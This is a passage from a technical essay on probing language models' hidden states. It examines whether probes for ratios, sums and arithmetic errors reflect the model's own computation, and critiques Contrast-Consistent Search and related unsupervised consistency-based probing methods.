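The poor transfer between notations described earlier is particularly damaging for ratios. Suppose that a probe fitted to ordinary decimals reads the base-2 logarithm of every number in scientific notation 0.2 too high. The error cancels when both numbers are in scientific notation, but when only one is, the probe overestimates that number relative to the other. It then gets their order wrong if the other number is larger by less than about 15%. Training on both notations can correct this offset, but only for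 the notations in the training data.

### When the probe does the subtraction

A more basic problem affects both probes at the last token. Suppose the hidden state there contains the two log-magnitudes along different directions $p$ and $q$:

$$h = p\,\log_2 a + q\,\log_2 b + \text{other information}.$$

A linear probe can have weights $w$ with $w\cdot p = 1$ and $w\cdot q = -1$. If the other information also contributes nothing to the probe's output, the output is exactly $\log_2(a/b)$. The model may never have computed a ratio, because the probe itself subtracts $\log_2 b$ from $\log_2 a$.

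For ridge regression this is more than a possibility. With $H$ for the matrix of hidden states and $y$ for the labels, both centred on their averages, the fitted weights are

$$w = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top y .$$

The weights are a linear function of the labels. The labels for the log-ratio are those for $\log_2 a$ minus those for $\log_2 b$, so

$$w_{a/b} = w_a - w_b .$$

A log-ratio probe always equals the difference between two magnitude probes when all three are fitted to the same hidden states with the same penalty, so it adds no information beyond those two.

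The log-ratio probe's advantage over subtraction does not show that the last token holds something beyond the separate magnitudes, because the two methods used different hidden states. The magnitudes may be easier to read at the last token, where the probe can also use different weights for $a$ and $b$. Yuchi and colleagues did not fit separate magnitude probes there.

A classifier can compute the comparison in the same way, because $a$ is larger than $b$ exactly when $\log_2 a - \log_2 b$ is positive. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the four models with much better classifiers compare the numbers internally. They may be right, but the training objective could also explain the better results. Logistic regression gives most weight to pairs near the boundary, whereas ridge regression penalises errors at every ratio. Logistic regression could therefore order close pairs better even if the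 hidden state contained only the two magnitudes.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons of facts that a model recalls. El-Shangiti and colleagues predicted the answers to questions about birth and death dates almost perfectly from five directions at the last token. Keeping the number of directions small doesn't resolve the ambiguity, since a single direction is enough for the subtraction.

### A model that holds both numbers before comparing them

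In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found a case that closely matches this description. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is" and traced how it chose between the two-digit numbers. The model makes no mistakes on this task.

In layer 14, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The hidden state there now contains both sizes along nearly perpendicular directions (the cosine between them is −0.08). On the plane formed by these directions, a straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is, so a linear classifier would succeed before the main comparison happens. Neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a single direction that indicates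 which number is larger.

Interventions support this account. In one, Hindupur and colleagues ran the model on 12 and 61, but replaced the hidden state's position on the plane with its position from a run on 99 and 61. The model then answered 12. It still used the digits in its own prompt but treated the first number as the larger one. Across 400 held-out cases, such swaps succeeded 81% of the time when the first number differed between runs and 94–95% when the second did. Freezing 12 neurons in layers 14 and 15 greatly weakened the effect, which indicates that the comparison happens largely after the point where a probe could already read the result.

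The stages aren't perfectly separate. A direction trained to control the answer at layer 13 partly encoded the outcome of the comparison as well as the second number. The intervention pairs also differed by at least ten and had different first digits, so the experiment doesn't show how the model handles numbers like 57 and 58. It does show that a comparison probe can succeed before the model has finished the comparison.

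### Controls that could tell the cases apart

One control is to fit probes for $\log_2 a$, $\log_2 b$ and the log-ratio at the same token, then compare their errors. Because the weights subtract, so do the errors:

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_{a/b}) = \operatorname{Var}(e_a) + \operatorname{Var}(e_b) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(e_a,e_b).$$

If the model stores the two magnitudes separately with independent noise, the covariance of their errors is zero and the log-ratio error is larger than either magnitude error. A log-ratio error far below both magnitude errors would be evidence of a stored ratio. The test has to use numbers of one length at a time, because any error about the length cancels in the log-ratio when both numbers have the same length.

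*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) includes this kind of comparison for a transformer that reads strings of symbols. From the same position, probes recovered the counts of two opposite symbols and the difference between them almost exactly. Because the difference can be calculated from the two counts, recovering it adds no further evidence about what the model represents.

Another control is to choose a target that a linear probe can't assemble from separate parts. The absolute log-ratio $|\log_2 a - \log_2 b|$ measures how far apart two numbers are without indicating which is larger. If the hidden state contains only features of $a$ and features of $b$, a linear probe can output only a sum $f(a)+g(b)$. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two log-magnitudes, independent and rescaled to be uniform between 0 and 1. The variance of $|u-v|$ is $1/18$. For a given $u$, the average of $|u-v|$ is $u^2-u+\tfrac12$,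 which has a variance of $1/180$. The same holds for $v$, so the best possible sum has

$$R^2 = \frac{2/180}{1/18} = 0.20 .$$

An R-squared well above 0.20 would show that the hidden state contains features that depend on both numbers together. The model could still produce such features by mixing its inputs in some general way, so an intervention would also be necessary.

| Control | Result that would favour a ratio or comparison made by the model | Run by Yuchi and colleagues? |
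|---|---|---|
| Magnitude probes at the last token | The log-ratio error is far below the magnitude errors | No |
| Probe for the absolute log-ratio | R-squared is well above 0.20 | No |
| Same numbers in a prompt that doesn't ask for a comparison | The log-ratio probe gets much worse | No |
| Baseline using only the leading digits | The classifier beats it on close pairs | No |
| Intervention along the log-ratio direction | The model's choice changes as predicted, and random directions have less effect | No |

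To check how accurate and general the probes are, they used held-out questions, compared the three methods at different ratios, and tested how well the magnitude probes transfer between notations. They acknowledge that they did not investigate how the model uses the representations when it answers.

### Ratios between quantities with units

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, did use interventions to test whether models use differences between logarithms. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". The log-ratio of the two quantities is the log-ratio of the numerals plus the log-ratio of the units. In base 10,

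$$\log\frac{110}{1.2} + \log\frac{0.01}{1} \approx 1.96 - 2 = -0.04 ,$$

so 1.2 m is slightly larger. Accuracy fell sharply in pairs as close as this.

They trained interventions that replaced parts of a hidden state with parts from other prompts. One version treated the numeral log-ratio and the unit log-ratio as the variables to replace, and another used the total log-magnitude of each quantity. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the log-ratio version changed the answer as predicted more often than any alternative, at every layer they reported. This is better evidence that the model uses the log-ratios than a successful probe would be, because replacing a log-ratio that was readable but unused would not change the answer.

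Other results from Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the model uses something cruder than a ratio. They tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one metric length over the other. Predicting from the true log-ratio of the two lengths gave an R-squared of 0.69, and using the numeral and unit log-ratios separately raised this only to 0.71. Using only the signs of those two log-ratios, which show which numeral and which unit is larger, gave 0.82. For pairs within a factor of about 1.6, the three figures were 0.02, 0.06 and 0.76. The size of each ratio therefore seems to matter much less than its direction. The interventions don't contradict this, since they were scored only by which quantity the model chose.

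They also found that the log-ratio of two quantities was much easier to read from a hidden state than the ordinary difference between them. This fits logarithmic spacing, but the regression could have computed the log-ratio by subtracting one quantity's logarithm from the other's.

### Fractions and multiples

None of these comparison experiments tests a ratio stated in the text, such as "3/4" or "three times as many". The log-ratio probe estimates how many times larger one number is than the other, but the prompt only requires the model to pick the larger number, which it can do without representing any ratio.

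*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) probed models trained on artificial languages for frequencies, which are ratios of counts. An example is the share of a character's appearances that are followed by a particular second character. Transformers encoded these frequencies for sequences of two and three characters better than other types of network did, but they had no clear advantage for the raw counts. This pattern is hard to explain if the probes were just dividing one readable count by another. However, the comparison is between architectures, so it doesn't establish how any one model represents a frequency.

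*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) examines a transformer trained on a simple numerical task rather than on language. Given $x_1$, $y_1$ and $x_2$, the model has to predict $y_2$, where $y = wx$ for some unknown $w$. It could compute $y_1/x_1$ and multiply it by $x_2$, or get the same answer by computing $x_2/x_1$ and multiplying it by $y_1$. Because the model might store a ratio $I$ in a distorted form, the paper probes for a polynomial $a_1 I + a_2 I^2 + \dots + a_n I^n$ that is a linear function of the hidden state.

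Written fractions would allow a similar test in language models, especially if the probe's target is the value $a/b$ instead of its logarithm. The logarithm is the sum of a term that depends only on $a$ and a term that depends only on $b$, but the value can't be written this way. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and equally likely to be any digit from 1 to 9, the best approximation of $a/b$ by a sum $f(a)+g(b)$ has an R-squared of about 0.84. A linear probe that did clearly better on held-out fractions would have to use features that combine the numerator and the denominator.

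## Probing for the sum of two numbers

A linear probe can compute the log-ratio of two numbers by subtracting one log-magnitude from the other. Their sum is not a linear function of the log-magnitudes, so a probe for sums needs a different design, and its success needs a different interpretation.

### Why logarithms give ratios but not sums

Both 100 + 300 and 200 + 200 make 400. In base 10, the logarithms of the first pair add up to 2 + 2.48 = 4.48, and those of the second to 2.30 + 2.30 = 4.60. A probe that adds the logarithms therefore gives different outputs for two pairs with the same total. It also gives the same output for 100 and 400, which total 500, as for 200 and 200, because the sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of the product, and 100 × 400 = 200 × 200.

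Other weights don't solve the problem. Suppose the probe's output is

$$u\log_{10} a + v\log_{10} b + c .$$

The probe gives 100 + 300 and 300 + 100 the same output only if $u$ equals $v$. The output for 200 + 200 then matches only if $4.48u = 4.60u$, so $u$ must be zero and the probe outputs a constant.

A linear probe can still approximate the sum. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and evenly spread between 100 and 999, the best linear fit to $a+b$ from their logarithms has an R-squared of about 0.93. But its root-mean-square error is nearly 100, so the probe would often get even the hundreds digit wrong.

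A simple test of a sum probe is whether it gives the same output for 100 + 300 and 200 + 200 but a different output for 100 + 400. Zhu and colleagues did not report such a test for their probe of the model's answer. That probe could have scored well by averaging the log-magnitudes of the two addends.

### Raw values and periodic codes

If the hidden state contains the raw values $a$ and $b$ along separate directions, a linear probe can output $a+b$ exactly by giving each value a weight of one. As with log-ratios, the probe would then be doing the arithmetic itself.

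This method needs very precise values. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the representations of 0 to 99 in GPT-J, an older open model, with an R-squared of 0.997. Adding positions on this line gave the right total less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. That fit leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of two of them is smaller than half a unit only about 18% of the time, so the low score is about what we would expect.

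With periodic codes, addition means adding angles. On the period-10 circle, 237 is at 252° and 485 is at 180°. Together they make 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 722. In coordinates, with $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ for the two angles,

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b .$$

A linear probe can't form the products on the right-hand side from separate features of $a$ and $b$. If the last digits are independent and evenly distributed, it can't approximate them either. For any $a$, the left-hand side then averages zero over the possible values of $b$, so the best linear prediction is a constant. Logistic regression would likewise give each possible last digit of the sum a probability of one in ten.

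Like the absolute log-ratio, the last digit of a sum is therefore a good test of whether the hidden state combines the two numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that in a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, a linear probe at the answer position could read the last digits of both numbers but could barely read the last digit of their sum.

### Reading the correct answer when the model is wrong

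*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, published in July 2025, studies three-digit additions with totals below 1,000. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan used Gemma 2 2B IT, a small instruction-tuned model with 26 layers. They gave it two solved examples followed by a new addition, and probed the hidden state at the equals sign in every layer. They trained the probes to predict the hundreds digit of the answer, which is the next token because Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time.

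Gemma got only 3,329 of 319,972 additions wrong, and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of those. Sun and colleagues therefore selected 800 additions, with 100 for each hundreds digit from 2 to 9 and a balance of right and wrong answers. They trained on 70% of these and tested on the rest.

They compared four probes:

- a linear regression, with its output rounded to the nearest digit
- a circular probe, which reads the digit from an angle
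- a logistic regression with a separate score for each digit
- a neural network with 512 hidden units.

The linear regression did poorly at every layer. The other three probes improved with depth, reaching about 92% accuracy for the digit that Gemma was about to write and over 90% for the correct digit. A probe that copied Gemma's digit would have matched the correct one only around half the time. The hidden state must therefore contain information about the correct answer that Gemma's output does not reflect.

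Sun and colleagues see the circular probe's success as support for a circular code, but the logistic probe did equally well without assuming a circle. None of the totals began with 0 or 1, so the data also could not show whether 9 and 0 are neighbours in the code.

### Detecting errors

They also trained detectors to predict whether Gemma's digit would be correct. One design compared a probe for Gemma's digit with a probe for the correct digit and reported an error when the two disagreed. Another trained a single network directly on right and wrong answers. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, but most detectors exceeded 90% in the later ones, and the best reached 95.4%.

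A detector could achieve this partly by recognising hard questions, because Sun and colleagues balanced the data by digit and correctness but not by difficulty. The wrong answers come from the 1% of additions that Gemma fails, while the correct ones come mostly from easy additions. Suppose Gemma made errors only on totals within five of a multiple of 100, such as 698 or 703. About a tenth of the correct answers would also have totals in that range, so a detector that labelled every such total as an error would classify about 95% of the answers correctly.

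Problem difficulty matters a lot in a related study of longer solutions to maths problems. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an error probe on Qwen2.5-3B. The probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one 95% of the time. For right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the wrong solution would score higher in only about 65% of such pairs.

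A detector is also less useful when the model rarely makes errors. Given two solved examples, Gemma got 1.4% of ordinary additions wrong. At that rate, a detector that was 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers would catch 1,330 of the 1,400 errors in 100,000 additions, but it would also flag 4,930 correct answers.

### Transfer to worked solutions

Sun and colleagues next tested their detectors on worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems. They kept the problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit values, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. This gave 685 steps, with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong results. Detectors trained only on bare additions were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves.

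In a harder test, Gemma wrote its steps in ordinary prose. The probes for this test had been trained on bare additions of numbers with up to five digits. The table gives the best accuracy in each setting.

| What the probe predicts | Bare additions | Steps written as equations | Steps in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's digit | about 92% | about 92% | 87% |
| The correct digit | over 90% | 80–90% | 69% |
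| Whether the model is right | about 95% | 80–90% | 72% |

In prose, the correct digit became much harder to read than the model's own digit, so information about the correct answer seems to depend more on the format.

Sun and colleagues also prompted Gemma to redo the equation steps that a detector had flagged. Gemma corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 detected errors, so locating an error was usually not enough to fix it. The pattern was similar in Phi-3, a model from a different family.

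### Whether the model has computed the sum

These results show that a probe can decode a digit of the correct sum. Whether the model has computed that sum is a separate claim, because the probe could be adding the two numbers itself. The hundreds digit is a weak target in this respect. From raw values of $a$ and $b$, a logistic probe can give each digit $k$ the score

$$k(a+b) - 50k(k+1) ,$$

which is highest for the correct hundreds digit. For 237 + 485, the scores for 6, 7 and 8 are 2,232, 2,254 and 2,176. The linear regression's failure counts somewhat against this explanation, since it could have used the same values. But it had only 560 training examples for hidden states with 2,304 entries, so it may simply have overfitted.

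Sun and colleagues used neural-network probes to read the digits of the two input numbers from layer 5, with 88–100% accuracy. Probes at that layer could not predict the sum well, however. The researchers conclude that probes at later layers probably refine partial, noisy information about the sum instead of doing the addition from scratch.

The change with depth supports this conclusion, but learning to add is harder than learning to read a digit, and 560 examples may be too few. A direct control would be to train a probe on the input digits, using the same 560 additions. More data would also help; *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) used 4,500 additions to train linear probes for individual digits of a sum.

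Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest what the partial information might be. They studied Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. Each digit of the total depends on the sum of its own column and the carry from the columns to its right. If those columns add up to $r_1, r_2, \dots$, starting with the nearest, the carry is

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

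rounded down. Column sums of 14 and 11 give $\Phi = 1.51$, for instance, and a carry of 1.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ with some noise before rounding. They estimate the noise's standard deviation at about 0.05. With that much noise, the estimate for a true value of 1.02 would fall below 1 about 34% of the time, but the estimate for 1.2 almost never would. As expected under this account, the errors clustered near whole numbers. The account also explains how one hidden state can point to two answers, since the correct and incorrect digits share a column sum and differ only in the carry.

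In the final layer, their logistic probes read the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. The first result is good evidence that the model computes the sum, because a linear probe can't assemble the last digit of a sum from separately stored digits. The correct digit of the total was harder to recover. Replacing the model's digits with those of a probe for the correct answer fixed only 32% of the wrong digits. In another test, combining the probes for column sum and carry gave 86.7% accuracy, and replacing the carry probe's output with the true carry raised this to 96.0%. So the model usually computes the column sum, but its hidden state often doesn't contain a reliable carry.

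In other cases, the model may not form a sum. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) examines questions that require a model to recall two numbers and add them. When DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 answered wrongly, the two numbers were still decodable, but the models had apparently not formed the sum.

The order in which results appear can also provide evidence of computation. *States Hidden in Hidden States* (2024) reports that when a model adds four numbers, probe accuracy peaks earlier for the sum of the last three numbers than for the total of all four. This is consistent with the model keeping a running total, but the partial sum could appear first without contributing to the full total.

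### Whether the model uses the sum to answer

The evidence here comes from interventions. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260 with 99.7% accuracy, then removed waves from the outputs of its attention and feed-forward components. Accuracy fell to 5.9% when they removed the slow waves and to 27.1% when they removed the fast ones. Removing slow waves from the feed-forward components alone caused errors of 10, 50 or 100, usually with the last digit still correct. Removing fast waves from attention alone caused errors of less than six. The model evidently combines a rough size with a set of remainders.

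Kantamneni and Tegmark tested for the sum more directly. They modelled the hidden state at the last token by applying their helix formula to $a+b$ alone, then inserted the result into a run on a different addition. In GPT-J this strongly raised the score of the answer to the original addition, which is good evidence that later layers use the sum itself. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. They could not isolate the step that combines the angles of $a$ and $b$.

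At the last position before an answer, however, what looks like a representation of the sum could just represent the next digit. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, separated the two in Gemma4-12B, using additions and subtractions with results up to 99. They first found 22 directions in a late layer that control the answer. When they replaced the hidden state's components along these directions with those from another problem, the model gave that problem's complete answer 69–86% of the time. They then isolated 13 directions that do not affect the choice of the next digit. For two results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, replacing only the components along these 13 directions left the first digit unchanged but changed the second to the other problem's in 77.6% of cases. The model had therefore computed both digits before writing either,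 and it used the second one step later.

The evidence that models use carries is much weaker. Wen and colleagues changed an output digit by moving the hidden state from one carry value towards the next. But they did this in the final layer, where moving a state towards states that produce a 5 will favour a 5 whether or not the model uses the carry.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used a stricter test on Olmo-3-7B. Dalton swapped carry information between pairs of additions, matched so that changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Although probes could read the carry, the swap gave the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 pairs for the fully trained model and 1.6% for an earlier version. Copying whole hidden states just before the relevant calculation never worked. Dalton notes that he may have intervened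 in the wrong places or the model may spread the carry over many positions.

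## The proposal to replace labels with options that sum to one

The probes for ratios and sums described above all needed correct values for training, which nobody has for many quantities. For example, a model may have an internal estimate of how likely a claim is, but there are no known values of that estimate to train a probe on. An alternative is to search the hidden states for a function that follows the rules of probability. The simplest such rule is that the probabilities of exhaustive, mutually exclusive options sum to one.

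### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced a method of this kind for yes-no questions, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). CCS writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. CCS runs the model on both and takes the hidden state $\phi$ at the last token of each.

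The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only this word would output 1 for one text and 0 for the other in every pair. It would meet all the requirements below without answering any question. CCS therefore subtracts the average "Yes" state $\mu^+$ from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state $\mu^-$ from every "No" state:

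$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^- .$$

Both groups now have an average of zero, so a weighted sum of the entries no longer tells them apart on average.

The probe is a linear function followed by a sigmoid, $p(x) = \sigma(w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, as in logistic regression. Instead of comparing its output with labels, CCS minimises the sum of two losses over all contrast pairs. The consistency loss penalises pairs whose probabilities do not add up to one:

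$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1\right]^2 .$$

A probe that always outputs 0.5 makes this loss zero. To exclude that degenerate solution, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which penalises the smaller of the two probabilities:

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\right\}^2 .$$

After training, CCS averages $p(x_i^+)$ and $1-p(x_i^-)$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. Like other probes fitted to contrast pairs, it doesn't determine whether "above 0.5" means yes or no, so Burns and colleagues evaluated it with whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

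They also suggested a way to tell which group is true without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the group it falls into is the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions in this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### How well CCS worked

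Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had already included most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

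CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put a series of absurd questions and answers before the real question. In UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, this lowered the accuracy of the adjusted written answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The researchers had hoped to show that CCS finds correct answers even when the model imitates false text. But a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the written answers may have become less accurate only because the prompt was unusual.

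These accuracies show that hidden states contain a direction related to the right answer, and that a search without labels can often find it. It is less clear how much the consistency requirement contributes. Using the first principal component of the differences between the two states in each pair, without any requirement about sums, gave 70.1%. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Part of that accuracy comes from choosing the better of the two readings after seeing the test answers, which lifts any probe above 50%.

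### Why the confidence term removes intermediate probabilities

CCS was designed for questions with clear answers. For a probability such as a 30% chance of rain, the confidence loss works against the correct value. Suppose that the probe outputs 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for no rain. The consistency loss is zero, but the confidence loss is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Lowering the first output reduces the confidence loss, and the consistency loss then pulls the second output upwards to keep the sum at one. If $a$ is the smaller output and $b$ the larger, the total is

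$$(a+b-1)^2 + a^2 ,$$

which is zero only when $a=0$ and $b=1$. Every intermediate value costs something, and the cost is highest for the most uncertain events.

The worst case is a fair coin, where a probe that correctly gives heads and tails 0.5 each has a loss of 0.25. If the probe instead outputs the same number $c$ for every input, the loss is $(2c-1)^2 + c^2$. Roger points out that this is lowest at $c=0.4$, where it equals 0.2. On coin tosses, the CCS loss is therefore lower for a probe that gives both sides 0.4 than for one that gives the right probabilities.

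In practice, the probe's outputs don't all reach 0 or 1, because a sigmoid does so only with infinitely large weights. The outputs still can't be taken as the model's degrees of belief. Roger also found that the loss on new data was sometimes above 0.2, worse than always giving the best constant output, because the probe confidently called both answers true or both false. It had overfitted, satisfying the constraint on the training pairs but not in general. Burns and colleagues list calibrated probabilities and questions without clear-cut answers among the improvements still to make.

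Removing the confidence loss also lowered accuracy when Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which the full method works well. Accuracy was 87–100% with the full method, 81–100% with the confidence loss alone, and only 60–70% with the consistency loss alone. They then fixed the length of $w$ and removed directions in which the training data don't vary at all, to block the two ways a linear probe can output exactly 0.5 for everything, but this hardly improved the accuracy of the consistency loss alone.

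They explain that a probe can be nearly constant without being exactly constant. Along a direction in which hidden states barely differ, every output is close to 0.5, so every pair adds up to about one. The confidence loss rewards outputs far from 0.5, so it favours directions along which hidden states vary a lot. In contrast pairs, truth is often one of the largest sources of variation, because the researcher built the pairs to differ in little else.

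Schouten and Bloem propose to measure consistency relative to overall variation. For centred hidden states $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$, one version of their method looks for the direction that minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i \left(w\cdot(x_i^+ + x_i^-)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(w\cdot x_i^+\right)^2 + \left(w\cdot x_i^-\right)^2} .$$

The ratio is 0 if the two states in each pair are exact opposites along $w$ and 2 if they are identical. Choosing a direction with little variation does not lower the ratio, because the numerator and denominator shrink together. Where CCS gave reliable results, this method matched its accuracy almost exactly. The method has no term that rewards certainty, but Schouten and Bloem tested it only on true and false statements, not on probabilities.

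### Three or more options

Two years earlier, Hänni, Laurito and colleagues (2023), in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, had proposed a different replacement. They objected that real probabilities needn't be near 0 or 1, and wanted to drop the confidence loss to see if the probe would then represent uncertainty better. To prevent the constant answer of 0.5, they suggested adding questions with more than two options and requiring each question's probabilities to sum to one. If a question has options $o_1,\dots,o_k$, the natural extension of the consistency loss is

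$$L = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} p(o_j) - 1\right)^2 .$$

Their main recipe builds four options from any two propositions. With $P$ as "2+2=4" and $Q$ as "cats are mammals", the options are:

- $P$ and $Q$
- $P$ and not $Q$
- not $P$ and $Q$
- not $P$ and not $Q$.

Exactly one of these is true, whatever $P$ and $Q$ are, so the researcher doesn't need to know any answers.

They also considered a stronger set of constraints, which connects the combinations to the propositions themselves:

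$$p(P) = p(P \text{ and } Q) + p(P \text{ and not } Q),$$
$$p(\text{not } P) = p(\text{not } P \text{ and } Q) + p(\text{not } P \text{ and not } Q).$$

For example, outputs of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four combinations sum to one, so they satisfy the four-way constraint even if the probe gives $P$ on its own a probability of 0.6. The stronger version requires that probability to be 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. However, it is stronger only when combined with the original rule that $p(P)$ and $p(\text{not } P)$ sum to one. Without that rule, a probe that always outputs zero satisfies both equations.

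A third possibility was to use mathematical questions that have a finite list of answers and that one could reasonably be uncertain about. The example is a digit of pi so far along that nobody would be expected to know it, which leaves ten options. The plan was also to try the resulting probe on chance events, such as "My next coin toss will land heads".

One reader replied to the proposal, agreeing that the confidence loss was not quite right. The reader first doubted that combinations of propositions could exclude degenerate solutions without that loss, but then decided that the idea had a reasonable chance. The reader still worried that open models of the time handled "and" and "or" too poorly for a linear probe to read the truth of sentences containing them.

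Using three or more options removes the ambiguity between yes and no, an advantage that Hänni and colleagues did not mention. With $k$ options, replacing every probability $p$ by $1-p$ changes the sum from one to $k-1$. That equals one only when $k=2$, so a single question with three options is enough to reject the swapped version of a correct probe.

### Finding concepts by the relations they satisfy

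A month later, *Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape* (Hänni, 2023) presented this idea as one case of a general method. The researcher lists some concepts and the relations they satisfy, turns each relation into a loss, and searches the model's activations for features that make the total loss small. Supervised probing is another case of this method, with each label treated as one more relation.

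The proposal is based on Ramsification, a technique from philosophy for giving meaning to the unfamiliar terms of a theory. Hänni illustrates it with a toy theory in which electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who doesn't know what "electron" or "charge" means can look for the two meanings that make these claims as true as possible. Strange, artificial meanings may fit equally well. Hänni hopes to avoid them by searching only among features that a trained model has learned, since those are more likely to correspond to natural concepts.

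On this view, CCS looks for something whose value for a statement is one minus its value for the negation. For probabilities, Hänni wants the relations between values to guarantee coherence, meaning that a single probability distribution over complete descriptions of the world accounts for every sentence's value. The advantage is that the researcher doesn't have to know any of the values. Hänni mentions a model's utilities as a case where researchers couldn't get labels, although he concedes that the expected value of any other random variable would satisfy the same rules for lotteries.

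He also argues that success with a few relations would be more telling than success with many labels. If a short list of relations is enough to locate a feature, it takes very little information to distinguish that feature from the model's others, so it must be natural for the model. The argument is sound only if the relations single out one feature. If several features satisfy them, something else determines which one is found, such as which varies most.

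Natural language is also ambiguous. "Suppose that A; then B" can express a conditional probability, a conjunction or an implication, and Hänni does not know how models interpret it. He suggests starting with a restricted set of sentences, such as combinations of claims that the height of a famous building lies between two given values. He says that nobody had yet run any of the proposed experiments, except those that predated the framework. Even without experiments, one can work out mathematically which wrong answers the constraints would exclude.

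### Constant answers and option counts

If every question has the same number of options $k$, a probe that always outputs $1/k$ has zero loss. Using four options instead of two only moves this degenerate solution from 0.5 to 0.25. The pi example has the same problem when used alone, because a probe that always outputs 0.1 also has zero loss. Since 0.1 is the sensible answer for a model that doesn't know the digit, we can't use this question to distinguish a good probe from one that ignores its input.

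Mixing two-option and four-option questions defeats the constant. For one question of each kind, a probe that always outputs $c$ has a total loss of

$$(2c-1)^2 + (4c-1)^2 = 20c^2 - 12c + 2 ,$$

which is lowest at $c=0.3$, where it equals 0.2. The table compares this with some other probes.

| Probe's output | Loss with two options | Loss with four options | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
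| Always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 with two options, 0.25 with four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last probe gets a perfect score even though it only counts the options. It is also easy to build. In the recipe based on $P$ and $Q$, every four-option text contains the word "and", but two-option texts don't have to. A linear probe that detects "and" can output 0.25 when the word is present and 0.5 when it is absent. These outputs are about −1.10 and 0 before the sigmoid, so the probe needs only a single direction in the hidden state.

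The stronger constraints don't help here, because $\tfrac12 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14$. Adding sentences with "or" wouldn't help either, because the probe could assign them $\tfrac34$. All these values follow from treating each simple proposition as an independent fair coin. The probability of a compound sentence is then the share of true-false combinations that make it true, which can be computed from the words "and", "or" and "not" without any knowledge of cats or arithmetic.

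CCS-style normalisation could remove part of the signal. If the researcher subtracts the average state of all conjunctions from each conjunction's state, and does the same for simple statements, a linear probe can no longer use the average difference between the two groups. But conjunctions are less probable than their parts on average, and a correct probe has to reflect this. The subtraction would therefore remove some of the information about probability along with the shortcut. Hänni and colleagues wondered in a footnote whether normalisation makes sense for propositions at all.

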